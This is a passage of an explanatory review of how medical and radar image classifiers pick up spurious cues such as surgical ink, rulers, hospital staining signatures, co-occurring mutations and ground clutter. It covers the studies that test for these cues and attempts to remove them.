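Some of the bars also made the network worse at ranking melanomas above benign moles, an ability the ink had left mostly intact. Two of them significantly reduced the AUC from 0.953, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520. An AUC of 0.520 is barely better than guessing, and no change of threshold could make a system that performs at that level useful. Sensitivity never exceeded 95.7% with any bar, so even the bar that made the network flag every benign mole left at least one melanoma unflagged.

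The changes in sensitivity were not statistically significant, but the study could have detected only large changes. Because there were 23 melanomas, each one accounts for more than four percentage points of sensitivity. The control sensitivity was 87.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67.9% to 95.5%.

A pasted bar may not look exactly like one that a camera records, but if pasting alone had confused the network, all six bars should have reduced specificity, and two caused no significant loss. The network was apparently responding to features of particular designs, such as thickness or position, rather than to the mere presence of a ruler. A clinic's false alarm rate could therefore depend on which company made its camera.

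Winkler and colleagues recommend leaving scale bars out of images for such networks unless the developer has specifically guarded against the effect. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that irrelevant marks changed the output of a market-approved device. They used selected images, so they don't measure how many patients received a wrong result because of a mark.

Other researchers have since reused the images. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) tried to make melanoma classifiers ignore such marks. It used the plain and inked images and made a third set by adding rulers to the plain ones.

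### The ruler story

A much better-known story is that an AI system learned to recognise rulers instead of cancer. It concerns a Stanford University research model trained on 129,000 images. Its developers reported in *Nature* in February 2017 that it performed as well as dermatologists.

Roberto Novoa, a Stanford dermatologist who helped develop the algorithm, described the ruler problem to The Daily Beast later that year. Dermatologists tend to measure a lesion only when it worries them, so the team's images with rulers were more likely to show cancer. The algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Novoa said developers would have to remove this bias before such systems could become popular.

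The story's source in the medical literature is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page article. Novoa is one of its five authors, and two of the others had also worked on the *Nature* paper.

Later versions of the story make a stronger claim. Weird Universe's *AI and the ruler*, a blog post that looks for the story's origin, quotes a retelling in which "saliency methods" revealed that a ruler was the "single most influential thing" the model looked for. Novoa told The Daily Beast only that a ruler made a malignant verdict more likely, which could be true of a model that relied mostly on the lesion and gave the ruler a little weight. The retelling also puts rulers in pictures of cancerous lesions, whereas in Novoa's account they appear beside lesions that look worrying, many of which turn out to be harmless.

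Novoa's description does not by itself establish even the weaker claim. A model that ignored rulers and judged every lesion correctly would still call lesions with rulers malignant more often, because more of them are malignant. To show that a ruler affects the model's output, someone has to add or remove it while keeping the lesion the same. Winkler and colleagues did this with scale bars, but on a different system. The Stanford developers knew their model and may well have been right about it, but the interview is weak evidence for a shortcut, and the model was not in use on patients.

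A heat map would not settle the matter either, because a bright patch over a ruler may reflect how the map was made as much as what the classifier uses. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that its heat maps consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper-right corner of images from HAM10000, a public collection of skin images. It attributes this to the mapping method, which responds strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges. The *CAMEO* software used the map to outline each lesion, so without a step to exclude the ruler, the error would have passed into every altered training image made from that outline.

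### Diagnosis with the lesion removed

Besides obvious marks like rulers and ink, a classifier might use things around a mole that nobody has thought to check. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) looked for these with a masking test in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, the main public collection for skin cancer research, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching resource for doctors.

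The team removed the medical information in stages. First they blacked out the lesion but kept its outline. Then they covered the outline with a black rectangle to hide the shape of the border. Finally they enlarged the rectangle until it usually covered at least 70% of the picture, to hide the lesion's size. At each stage they trained and tested new networks on images altered in the same way.

In a follow-up study, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) also replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of all the training images, so that every picture had the same background. The table gives the AUC for both studies.

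| What the network could use | ISIC, internal test | ISIC, uniform background | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 |
| Rectangle over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 |
| Rectangle over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 |

The networks still scored well above chance with most of the picture hidden. As a check, the team trained a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 0.5, which is chance level. The 2019 paper notes that 0.711 is higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved in an earlier study. That comparison is rough because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images and could see the lesions.

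External testing did not expose the problem. Networks trained on ISIC images still had an AUC of 0.715 on the Atlas with most of each image covered, which suggests that the two collections share some cues, as the COVID-19 collections did.

Even the largest rectangle left some information about the lesion. A lesion too big for the standard rectangle got a bigger one, so the rectangle's size still indicated that some lesions were very large, and its position showed where the lesion lay in the frame. This probably explains most of the 0.598 AUC in the last row, where the network had little else to learn from. Restoring the real background raised the AUC to 0.711, so the skin and the marks on it were informative too.

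A further experiment in 2019 gave neural networks ISIC's maps of five features that dermatologists look for, including pigment networks and streaks. Adding these maps to the full images did not improve the results, and networks given only the maps did worse than networks given only the surrounding skin. The maps may have been too coarse to help, since they show where a feature is but not whether it looks typical.

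All of these were research models trained on the altered images, so the results don't show how much a network uses the surroundings when the lesion is visible. In the first row of the table, a network given only the lesion on a uniform background scored 0.815, compared with 0.863 for the whole image, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the lesion.

The 2019 paper left it to future work to determine which surroundings were informative, although *CAMEO* cites it as implicating rulers, ink, hair and frame borders. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues labelled both collections by hand for seven possible spurious cues: rulers, ink, hair, dark corners, bubbles in the gel that doctors put on the skin, the edges of that gel, and coloured patches stuck on the skin. None had more than a modest correlation with cancer.

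That result also weakens Winkler's explanation of the ink effect, but only slightly, because FotoFinder's training images may have been quite different from the public ones.

Bissoto and colleagues thought the main cues were more likely to be differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see than several weak cues adding up to a strong one. If so, cropping out every ruler would leave most of the problem in place.

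The seven suspected cues could still become shortcuts in another dataset, because networks detect them easily. A network trained to find rulers in the ISIC images had an AUC of 0.982, and one trained to find ink had 0.978. The team then deliberately arranged the images so that the cues went with cancer in training and with harmless lesions in testing, or the reverse. Two ordinary networks did very well in training, but their AUCs fell to 0.526 and 0.447 on the test images.

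A method meant to reduce networks' reliance on the marks barely improved the first and raised the second only to 0.514. The comparison for the first is only approximate, because the team applied the method to a different type of network.

### Five classifiers, including two phone apps

In 2023, DeGrave, who led the COVID-19 marker study, audited five dermatology classifiers with Cai and other colleagues in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The public could use two of the classifiers on their phones. A journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, followed that December. The audit could not include some other prominent systems because their developers declined to share the models.

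| Classifier | Deployment level | Origin | One doubtful influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Research model | Rebuilt from the Stanford model's original training data | Pinker images look more benign |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Research model | Academic; a later version received a CE mark | Textured surrounding skin looks more benign |
| Scanoma | Consumer app | Training data unpublished | Pinker images look more malignant |
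| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Consumer app | Training data unpublished | Sensitive to darker surrounding skin |
| SIIM-ISIC | Research model | Imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition | Strongest tendency to treat darker surrounding skin as malignant |

The team obtained only the 2018 version of ModelDerm, so the findings don't automatically apply to the version with the CE mark.

The audit used counterfactual images, which are pictures that software has altered to make a classifier's answer more benign or more malignant. Two dermatologists separately examined thousands of pairs without knowing which version was which, and wrote down every difference they noticed. Because they were free to describe anything, the study could reveal cues that nobody had suspected.

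Many of the cues the classifiers used were medically sound. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and nearly always shifted the output towards malignant, as it would for a dermatologist. The one exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. The classifiers also responded to the number of colours in a lesion. DeepDerm and both phone apps used irregular pigment networks, and the SIIM-ISIC model was the most responsive to a blue-white veil.

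A classifier can still make errors when it relies on medically sound features. Scanoma flagged one benign lesion partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have wanted a biopsy too. Scanoma made a much less defensible mistake when it flagged another benign lesion partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

Several other features outside the lesion affected the classifiers. Hair usually made them more likely to call a dermoscopic image benign, but it could have the opposite effect in ordinary photographs. Brown spots on the surrounding skin moved some classifiers towards a benign answer and others towards a malignant one. Redness had similarly inconsistent effects.

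The overall tint of the picture also affected the classifiers. The team tested this directly by shifting the colours of all 20,260 images in their dermoscopic set and comparing the outputs before and after. Pinker images moved DeepDerm's output towards benign, by up to 0.17 on its scale, and Scanoma's towards malignant. Only the colours changed, so this is strong evidence that lighting or a camera's colour settings can change the answer of an app that people were using at home.

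The evidence on hair, spots and skin texture is somewhat weaker. DeGrave's team trained the software to make only changes that affected the classifier, but one altered picture could contain several changes. How often the dermatologists noticed a feature also depends on how common and visible it is, so this frequency doesn't measure how much the feature matters.

Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, and it consistently shifted predictions towards malignant. The effect was greatest in the SIIM-ISIC model, whose training images showed only light skin. The method could not distinguish darker skin from poorer lighting, but either would be a problem. Camera makers often tune colour settings for light skin, so a classifier that is sensitive to lighting could treat patients with darker skin differently even if it did not respond to skin tone itself.

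DeGrave and colleagues do not describe rulers as an influence, even on DeepDerm, an existing reproduction of the Stanford model that used the training data behind the ruler story. Rulers could still influence DeepDerm, since the team warns that its method provides little information about features that rarely appear in the images it examined.

The external test used DDI, a set of 282 photographs of melanomas and similar-looking lesions from Stanford's clinics. Of the study's three image sets, only DDI was known to share no pictures with any classifier's training data, and none of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on it. DDI also includes more varied skin tones and rarer diseases than the other sets, so the poor results can't be attributed to the doubtful cues, but they show that the higher scores on familiar images were a poor guide to performance on new ones.

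### Can the surrounding skin be useful evidence?

Some of these background features may carry real information about cancer. Brown spots can indicate age or long exposure to the sun, which raises the risk of melanoma. Hair and skin grooves give clues to where on the body a lesion is. Bissoto and colleagues also note that the skin around a lesion may provide legitimate context, so erasing it in their masking test could remove useful information.

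Even the people who ran the 2023 audit disagree about whether classifiers should use hair as a cue. Their paper says that hair might indicate body location and leaves open whether using it is desirable. But in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), co-author Roxana Daneshjou called one classifier's association between hairiness and melanoma risk incorrect.

If brown spots were informative because they reflect sun exposure, they should generally raise the estimated risk, but they lowered it for some classifiers. The training data may explain the difference. For example, one collection may have had many harmless age spots from older patients, while another had more melanomas on sun-damaged skin. In that case, each classifier learned a pattern specific to the patients in its training images and will make errors where patients are different.

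Even a reliable background feature may add little for a doctor, who already knows the patient's age and where the mole is. If a score partly reflects these, a doctor who uses it would count the same evidence twice, as in the hip fracture study. But a phone app may be used without a doctor, and then an estimate that takes sun damage into account could be better than one that ignores it. Asking users directly for their age and the mole's location is safer, and it also lets developers check how much each changes the result.

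Ink marks and rulers in a photo can help predict cancer because they show that a doctor was worried about the mole, and a hospital could measure how well they do so. But a system that relies on them repeats the doctor's suspicion, which doesn't help the patient, and a mole photographed at home has no surgical ink on it.

Reliance on colour balance has no comparable defence. DeGrave and colleagues consider it almost certainly undesirable, because a photograph's tint depends on the lamp and the camera. A user could test for it at home by photographing the same mole under two different lights.

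## Do pathology systems recognise the hospital instead of the disease?

Bissoto and colleagues suspected that skin cancer networks respond to traces of equipment and procedure that people can't see. In pathology, the study of diseased tissue, researchers have measured such traces directly. Networks can usually identify which hospital a tissue slide came from, much as Zech's network could with chest X-rays. It is harder to establish whether they use this information when assessing a tumour.

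### How a laboratory marks its slides

To prepare a slide, laboratory staff freeze a tissue sample, or fix it in formalin and embed it in paraffin wax. They cut a thin slice, put it on glass and stain it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then makes a digital image, which software divides into small square patches that a network can process.

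Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) explain in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that each step of preparing and scanning a slide varies between laboratories. Freezing and formalin leave different flaws in the tissue. The colours depend on the stain recipe and how long staff apply the stains, and scanners differ in calibration and resolution. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* adds slice thickness and image compression to these sources of variation. Together, these differences form a laboratory signature.

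The signature becomes a spurious cue when it correlates with the label, which often happens because hospitals treat different patients. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a study of prostate cancer AI, describes slides from groups of patients selected in different ways, so the mix of mild and aggressive cancers differed between hospitals and scanners. A network could learn that slides from a particular scanner tend to show more aggressive cancers, and would do well on any test set with the same imbalance.

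### Recognising the hospital

Howard and colleagues looked for laboratory signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of genetic data, clinical data and more than 20,000 digital slides from 24 types of tumour. Hundreds of hospitals and other organisations supplied the tissue, and many research teams use the collection to train and test their networks.

The team trained research models to identify which hospital slides came from, across six cancers. The average AUC for separating one hospital's slides from all the others ranged from 0.964 in squamous lung cancer to 0.998 in clear cell kidney cancer. A network given the patients' clinical details instead of their slides averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the models' performance.

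Developers often use software to standardise the colours of slides from different laboratories. Standardisation made the networks worse at recognising hospitals, but their average AUC on this task stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every method, including conversion to greyscale. Standardisation had little effect on texture, which differed between hospitals even more than colour did.

Howard and colleagues also simulated a laboratory signature, using 69 slides from the University of Pittsburgh alone. Networks had to pick out 23 of them, chosen at random. When all 23 carried an artificial staining flaw, the AUC was 1.00, and it stayed at or above 0.934 after colour correction. The researchers noted that scores for real hospitals had fallen in a similar range, and concluded that slide preparation contributes more to the signature than differences between patients do.

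A network can pick up a hospital's signature without any medical training. *Biased data, biased AI* ran 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions through DenseNet, a network trained on images of non-medical objects. A classifier could identify the institution from DenseNet's features with 70% accuracy. With features from KimiaNet, which has the same design but was trained to classify cancers on TCGA slides, accuracy was above 86%. The increase might mean that KimiaNet had learned to use the hospital as a cue for cancer type, or only that it had learned to describe tissue in more detail.

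### Keeping hospitals apart

Researchers using pooled data usually split patients at random, so most hospitals supply both training and test slides. A network can then learn which hospitals have many patients with a certain mutation and use this to make predictions on the test slides.

Suppose six hospitals each contribute 100 patients, and the numbers with the mutation at each hospital are 40, 30, 30, 20, 20 and 10 (these numbers are invented). A network that recognised only the hospital, and ranked patients by their hospital's mutation rate, would have an AUC of 0.64, which is about the same as many published mutation predictors.

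Howard and colleagues proposed a site-preserving split, which divides slides into three groups and keeps all slides from the same hospital together. Researchers train a network on two groups and test it on the third, then repeat this until each group has been the test set. Every test slide therefore comes from a hospital that the network has not trained on.

Assigning whole hospitals to groups at random could put most of the patients with the mutation in one group. The method therefore uses quadratic programming, a standard optimisation technique, to make the proportion of positive cases as equal as possible across groups. In the invented example, it would pair the hospital that has 40 cases with the one that has 10, and each hospital that has 30 cases with one that has 20. Each group would then have 50 cases among 200 patients, and the network that recognised only hospitals would do no better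 than guessing.

Howard and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on 58 patient and tumour characteristics. The AUC fell by 0.069 on average when they kept hospitals apart, but the change ranged from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Networks could predict 56 of the characteristics with the ordinary split, but could no longer predict 20 of those when hospitals were kept apart.

| What the network predicted | Cancer | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
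|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mutation in the gene *RHOA* | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Fusion of the gene *ALK* | Squamous lung | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Three years without progression | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Networks could still predict most characteristics that pathologists can see in the tissue. They predicted tumour grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look, about as well with either split. Several mutations also remained predictable, including *TP53* in breast cancer and *BRAF* in colorectal cancer. Performance fell mostly for characteristics with a less obvious effect on tissue, such as ancestry and some rarer mutations. Colour correction reduced the share of characteristics that became undetectable to between 17.5% and 26.8%,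 depending on the method, so it seems worth using even though it doesn't hide which hospital a slide came from.

A few of the AUCs are worse than guessing. This may be chance, since some of the mutations were rare, or a pattern from the training hospitals may have been reversed in the test hospitals.

A fall in AUC doesn't prove that a network relied on staining, because the split can also hide a real biological pattern that occurs at only one hospital.

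The team therefore also checked a hospital where relying on the signature could produce the wrong label. Of the hospitals that contributed breast cancer slides, only the University of Chicago had a majority of patients of African ancestry. If networks had learned to associate Chicago's staining with African ancestry, they should misclassify its patients of European ancestry. Networks trained with the ordinary split did make this error more often than networks that had not trained on Chicago's slides. This comparison tests reliance much more directly, but only 3 of the 20 Chicago patients had European ancestry.

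### Foundation models

Many newer pathology systems are built on a *foundation model*, a large network pretrained on many slides for others to reuse. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a research team or company trains a small classifier on the embeddings for its own task. If patches from the same hospital have similar embeddings whatever tissue they show, every classifier built on the model can easily detect which hospital a patch came from.

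*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) measured this in ten public models with a "robustness index". For each patch, the index compares how often the patches with the closest embeddings match its biology with how often they match its hospital. All ten models represented the hospital strongly. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later prostate cancer benchmark that summarises these results, only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1.0, the point at which biology outweighs the hospital. For nine of the ten, a classifier could predict the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy.

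Phuntsho and colleagues describe a larger benchmark, PathoROB, which tested 20 models on 99,392 patches from 34 medical centres. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on its version of the index, where 1 means full robustness, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Accuracy still dropped across hospitals after the benchmark's developers corrected both the slide colours and the embeddings.

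Newer models can encode the hospital more strongly than older ones. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared two models on 6,756 slides and found that TITAN, which produces one embedding for a whole slide, encoded the patient and institution more explicitly than the older CONCH. It concludes that any system built on these embeddings inherits the problem. However, such a system may not use the patient and institution information.

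Developers can also train a model to ignore the laboratory. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) did this for ten models, and Phuntsho and colleagues report that such training raised the average PathoROB index from about 0.72 to 0.87 while mostly preserving or improving performance on other tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports gains, but it used the PathoROB index to choose which version of each model to keep. Its PathoROB scores are therefore probably somewhat inflated, and its results on other benchmarks are a better guide.

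### Removing the hospital from UNI

*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025) is the clearest demonstration that a network can do without most of the hospital signal. Zhang took 80 breast cancer slides from TCGA, 20 from each of four hospitals. All came from White women aged 60 to 79, so age, sex and race can't explain much of the difference between hospitals. Zhang then used classifiers on the embeddings from 11 models to predict the hospital and, separately, which of two types of breast cancer a patch showed.

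Zhang then added a projection, a small network that converts a foundation model's embeddings into new ones without changing the model itself. One classifier uses the new embeddings to predict the cancer type and another uses them to predict the hospital. Training would normally adjust the projection to help both classifiers. Zhang reversed the sign of the adjustments that came from the hospital classifier, so they made the hospital harder to identify.

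Phuntsho and colleagues give more precise figures for UNI, a widely studied public model. Its AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while its AUC for identifying cancer type fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The table shows some of the other models. ResNet-50 is a general image network that Zhang included for comparison.

| Model | Hospital AUC before | Hospital AUC after | Cancer type AUC before | Cancer type AUC after |
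|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Virchow | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| TITAN | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In Zhang's test, TITAN had the lowest hospital AUC of all 11 models before the projection, but the data leakage audit found that it encoded institutions more explicitly than CONCH did. Zhang used small patches and the audit used whole slides, so a model's ranking seems to depend a good deal on the testing method.

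The small loss in cancer AUC may also be a little understated, because Zhang kept only the 4,029 patches that CONCH had already classified correctly with more than 80% confidence. These were mostly easy cases, and removing the hospital signal might lower the AUC more on difficult tissue. An AUC near 0.5 for predicting the hospital shows that one classifier could no longer identify it, but a different classifier might still succeed.

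### From decodable to used

These hospital AUCs show that the hospital can be decoded, but they don't show whether a diagnosis depends on it. After Zhang's projection removed most of the hospital signal, UNI's embeddings still supported a good cancer classifier. The original classifier might have ignored that signal, or it might have used it even though the other evidence was enough. The training and test slides came from the same four hospitals, so the experiment can't show whether the projection would help at a fifth.

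*With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a study of stomach tissue slides, gives an example of hospital information that probably goes unused. A classifier identified the hospital for 91% of slides, compared with 52% for always guessing the largest one. Subtracting each hospital's average embedding reduced this to 71%. A more thorough correction reduced it to below 60%, but the diagnostic model performed no better (0.825 against 0.827). The study concludes that the remaining hospital information is irrelevant to the task. That seems likely, although the more thorough correction may also have removed some useful information about disease, which would hide any benefit.

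Other results do suggest that classifiers use hospital cues. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust* traced classifiers' mistakes to images of other cancer types from the same hospital, as one would expect if shared staining made different cancers look alike to the model. The PathoROB experiments went further by varying how strongly the hospital correlated with the label. Phuntsho and colleagues report that errors increased as technical cues became more available to the classifier.

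Removing the hospital signal can also improve accuracy at new hospitals, which suggests that the signal had been lowering it. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology* (2026), Phuntsho and colleagues retrained part of UNI so that lung cancer slides from different hospitals had more similar embeddings. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across classes, rose from 81.6% to 83.8% at hospitals that had supplied no training data. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from the additional training.

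A paired-image test is more convincing, and pathology suits it well because a laboratory can scan the same glass slide twice. Phuntsho and colleagues describe such a test in their paper on ScanGen, a method for making models less sensitive to scanners. They used a research model built on Phikon to predict mutations in *EGFR*, a gene that affects the choice of lung cancer drugs. When they scanned the same specimens on different machines, the predictions varied substantially, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.389. ScanGen reduced this to 0.121 and raised the AUC from 0.738 to 0.768.

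The tissue was the same in every scan, so this is strong evidence that the scanner affected the model's output. As with surgical ink on moles, it doesn't prove that the model used the scanner as a shortcut. The model may have learned to associate one scanner's images with *EGFR* mutations, or unfamiliar colours may have disrupted its predictions. Changing the correlation between scanner and mutation in the training data, as Zech did with hospitals and pneumonia, would distinguish these explanations.

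### Mutations that occur together

A spurious cue can also come from the tumour itself. Laboratories normally run molecular tests to find *biomarkers*, features such as gene mutations that help doctors choose a treatment. Predicting them from an ordinary slide would be cheaper. But biomarkers often occur together, so a network can learn to predict one from the visible effects of another.

The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes a March 2026 study by Muhammad Dawood and colleagues that examined leading methods on more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. A network can, for example, predict mutations in the gene *BRAF* from signs of microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, because the mutations often occur in tumours with MSI.

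Accuracy fell substantially when Dawood and colleagues looked only at tumours that shared such a feature, for instance those with MSI or high-grade breast cancers. This resembles the matching test on hip fractures and is good evidence that the methods had relied on the features held constant. For some biomarkers, the networks were just over 80% accurate, while predictions from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record, were about 75% accurate.

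In *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a research model. They trained a network on slides from 731 patients to predict many genetic changes at once, and tested it on 645 patients from two other studies. The AUC was 0.93 for MSI, 0.86 for mutations in *RNF43* and 0.78 for *BRAF*. Among patients without MSI, the network was poor at separating tumours with mutations from those without, with AUCs mostly between 0.60 and 0.70.

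Leaving MSI out of the training labels made little difference. In one group of test patients, the AUC for *BRAF* was 0.77 with the MSI labels and 0.76 without them. Tumours with MSI often look distinctive, with many immune cells and pools of mucus, and the network apparently learned to recognise this appearance from the labels for *BRAF* and other mutations associated with MSI.

The Warwick researchers call this a shortcut. Gustav and colleagues disagree, arguing that the appearance of MSI tumours results from several genetic changes together and should not count as a confounder. They have a point, because the association is biological and should hold at other hospitals far better than one based on how a particular hospital stains its slides. The association could help a hospital decide which patients to send for a *BRAF* test.

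The Warwick view is more persuasive for choosing an individual patient's treatment. The network is likely to be wrong whenever a tumour has a *BRAF* mutation or MSI but not both, so it may miss mutations in tumours without MSI and raise false alarms in tumours with it. A hospital that already tests for MSI would learn little from the *BRAF* score.

### Pen marks and other artefacts

Pathologists often outline the tumour on a slide in pen, and these marks could mislead a network just as surgical ink on skin can. Most of the slides in Gustav's study had them. The team reviewed heat maps for 25 cases and found that the network responded mostly to the tumour and rarely to the pen. Marks appeared faintly in a few of the patches the network weighted most heavily. The researchers think the marks may have introduced a minor bias, or the network may have been responding to tissue at the edge of the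 tumour, where the lines tend to be.

This is moderate evidence against heavy reliance on pen marks in one research model. The pathologists had no common rule about what to mark, which would have made the pen marks less useful as a cue. The result might be different at a hospital where staff outline only cancers. Researchers could test the effect of the marks by wiping the slides clean, scanning them again and comparing the paired images.

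File compression is an even less conspicuous cue. Howard and colleagues cite earlier work in which JPEG compression quality strongly confounded classification on TCGA slides, but they did not test for this themselves. Some laboratories place many small samples on one slide, which creates another possible cue. The colorectal review describes a study by Bustos and colleagues that treated the slide and the sample's position on it as sources of bias and trained a network to ignore them.

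### How close these systems are to patients

All the evidence of reliance described here comes from research models, some built on public foundation models. Gustav and colleagues mention that research on predicting biomarkers from slides has led to clinically approved tools, but none of the studies in this section tested a marketed product for reliance on a scanner, hospital or correlated biomarker.

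EAGLE, a research model that predicts *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer, is closer to routine use than most. Its developers adapted it from a foundation model called Prov-GigaPath and tested it in a silent trial, where it processed 197 new samples in real time without affecting care. Phuntsho and colleagues report AUCs of 0.847 on internal tests, 0.870 at external centres and 0.890 in the silent trial. A model that relied heavily on its training hospitals' staining or scanners should have done worse elsewhere, so these results are reassuring on that point. They are less informative about whether EAGLE relies on tumour grade or other mutations, because the correlations between these features and *EGFR* mutations can persist from one hospital to the next.

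## What have satellite and radar systems learned from the background?

Long before anyone trained a network on tissue slides, people told a story about an army that wanted to find camouflaged tanks. In the story, researchers train a network on photographs of a forest with and without tanks. It perfectly sorts the photographs held back from training but does no better than chance on a new set. Eventually someone notices that the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to detect the weather.

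The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects decades of retellings, could not find a primary source. Citations usually lead back to Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research who published the story in 1992. The retellings also contradict one another. In Dreyfus's version, the tanks appear on the sunny day. In others, the network detects the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed, and the date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War.

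The tank story probably began with a question from the audience at a talk. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, about fifty years earlier, a speaker in Los Angeles had presented a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. The essay's best guess is that the talk described a tank detector for aerial photographs that Laveen Kanal and a colleague built in the early 1960s. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. An early report from the project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness, so the detector may not have been able to use that cue.

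The essay argues that biased datasets are real but probably don't often ruin systems in practice, because otherwise people would cite real examples instead of repeating a fiction. There is a real example involving military vehicles, at least in research, although the cue was in the ground rather than the sky.

### The ground around the vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from the echoes of radio pulses, so it works at night and in any weather. The standard test for programs that identify vehicles in such pictures is MSTAR, a public dataset that two US defence research agencies released in the late 1990s. Each small image shows one of ten types of military vehicle in its centre. The vehicle is bright, a dark shadow lies behind it, and the rest is *clutter*, the speckled echo from the ground.

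Developers normally train on MSTAR images from a radar looking down at 17° and test on images taken at 15°. Networks now get about 99% right, but this is an internal test, with the same kinds of vehicle on much the same ground. The scenes are all flat grassland, but *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the height, density and water content of vegetation affect the echo. In MSTAR these properties happen to differ between vehicle types, so the ground indicates which type of vehicle is present.

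In 2004 and 2005, before deep networks dominated the field, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter shared by the training and test images, according to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026). They also warned against assuming that MSTAR results would hold in real conditions.

Later researchers found the same problem in neural networks. Shaya describes a study by Belloni and colleagues in which blanking out the clutter reduced a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as blanking out the vehicle, which reduced it to 27%. The drop from blanking out the clutter may have occurred partly because the network had never processed an image with a blank background. Geng and colleagues ran a fairer test by replacing the clutter with other clutter, and accuracy still fell to between 50% and 60%.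 This is strong evidence that networks trained on MSTAR use the ground as a shortcut.

Li and colleagues estimated how much the ground contributes to a network's identification of a vehicle. They replaced the vehicle, the shadow and the ground clutter with noise in every combination, and averaged how much each region added to the score for the correct vehicle. Across eight networks, clutter supplied between 27% and 50% of the total. In the network where clutter supplied 50%, the vehicle supplied only 27%.

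Part of the cue was the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground, which differed between vehicle types in the same way in training and testing. When Li and colleagues randomised this ratio, the networks depended less on clutter, but the larger networks still used the clutter's texture. Varying the brightness during training, one of the safeguards the tank essay mentions, would therefore solve only part of the problem.

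### Removing the vehicle

Shaya asked whether newer data and newer networks had fixed the problem. The newer data came from ATRNet-STAR, a public benchmark of 40 civilian vehicle models in five scenes. Its creators had criticised MSTAR for using a single grass field. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, images with a black square over the vehicle, and images with everything outside that area blacked out.

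| What the network received | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle removed | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | not needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network still identified the vehicle 73.3% of the time when a black square hid it and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A much smaller square raised this only to 74.9%, so the information was spread across the ground rather than concentrated beside the vehicle.

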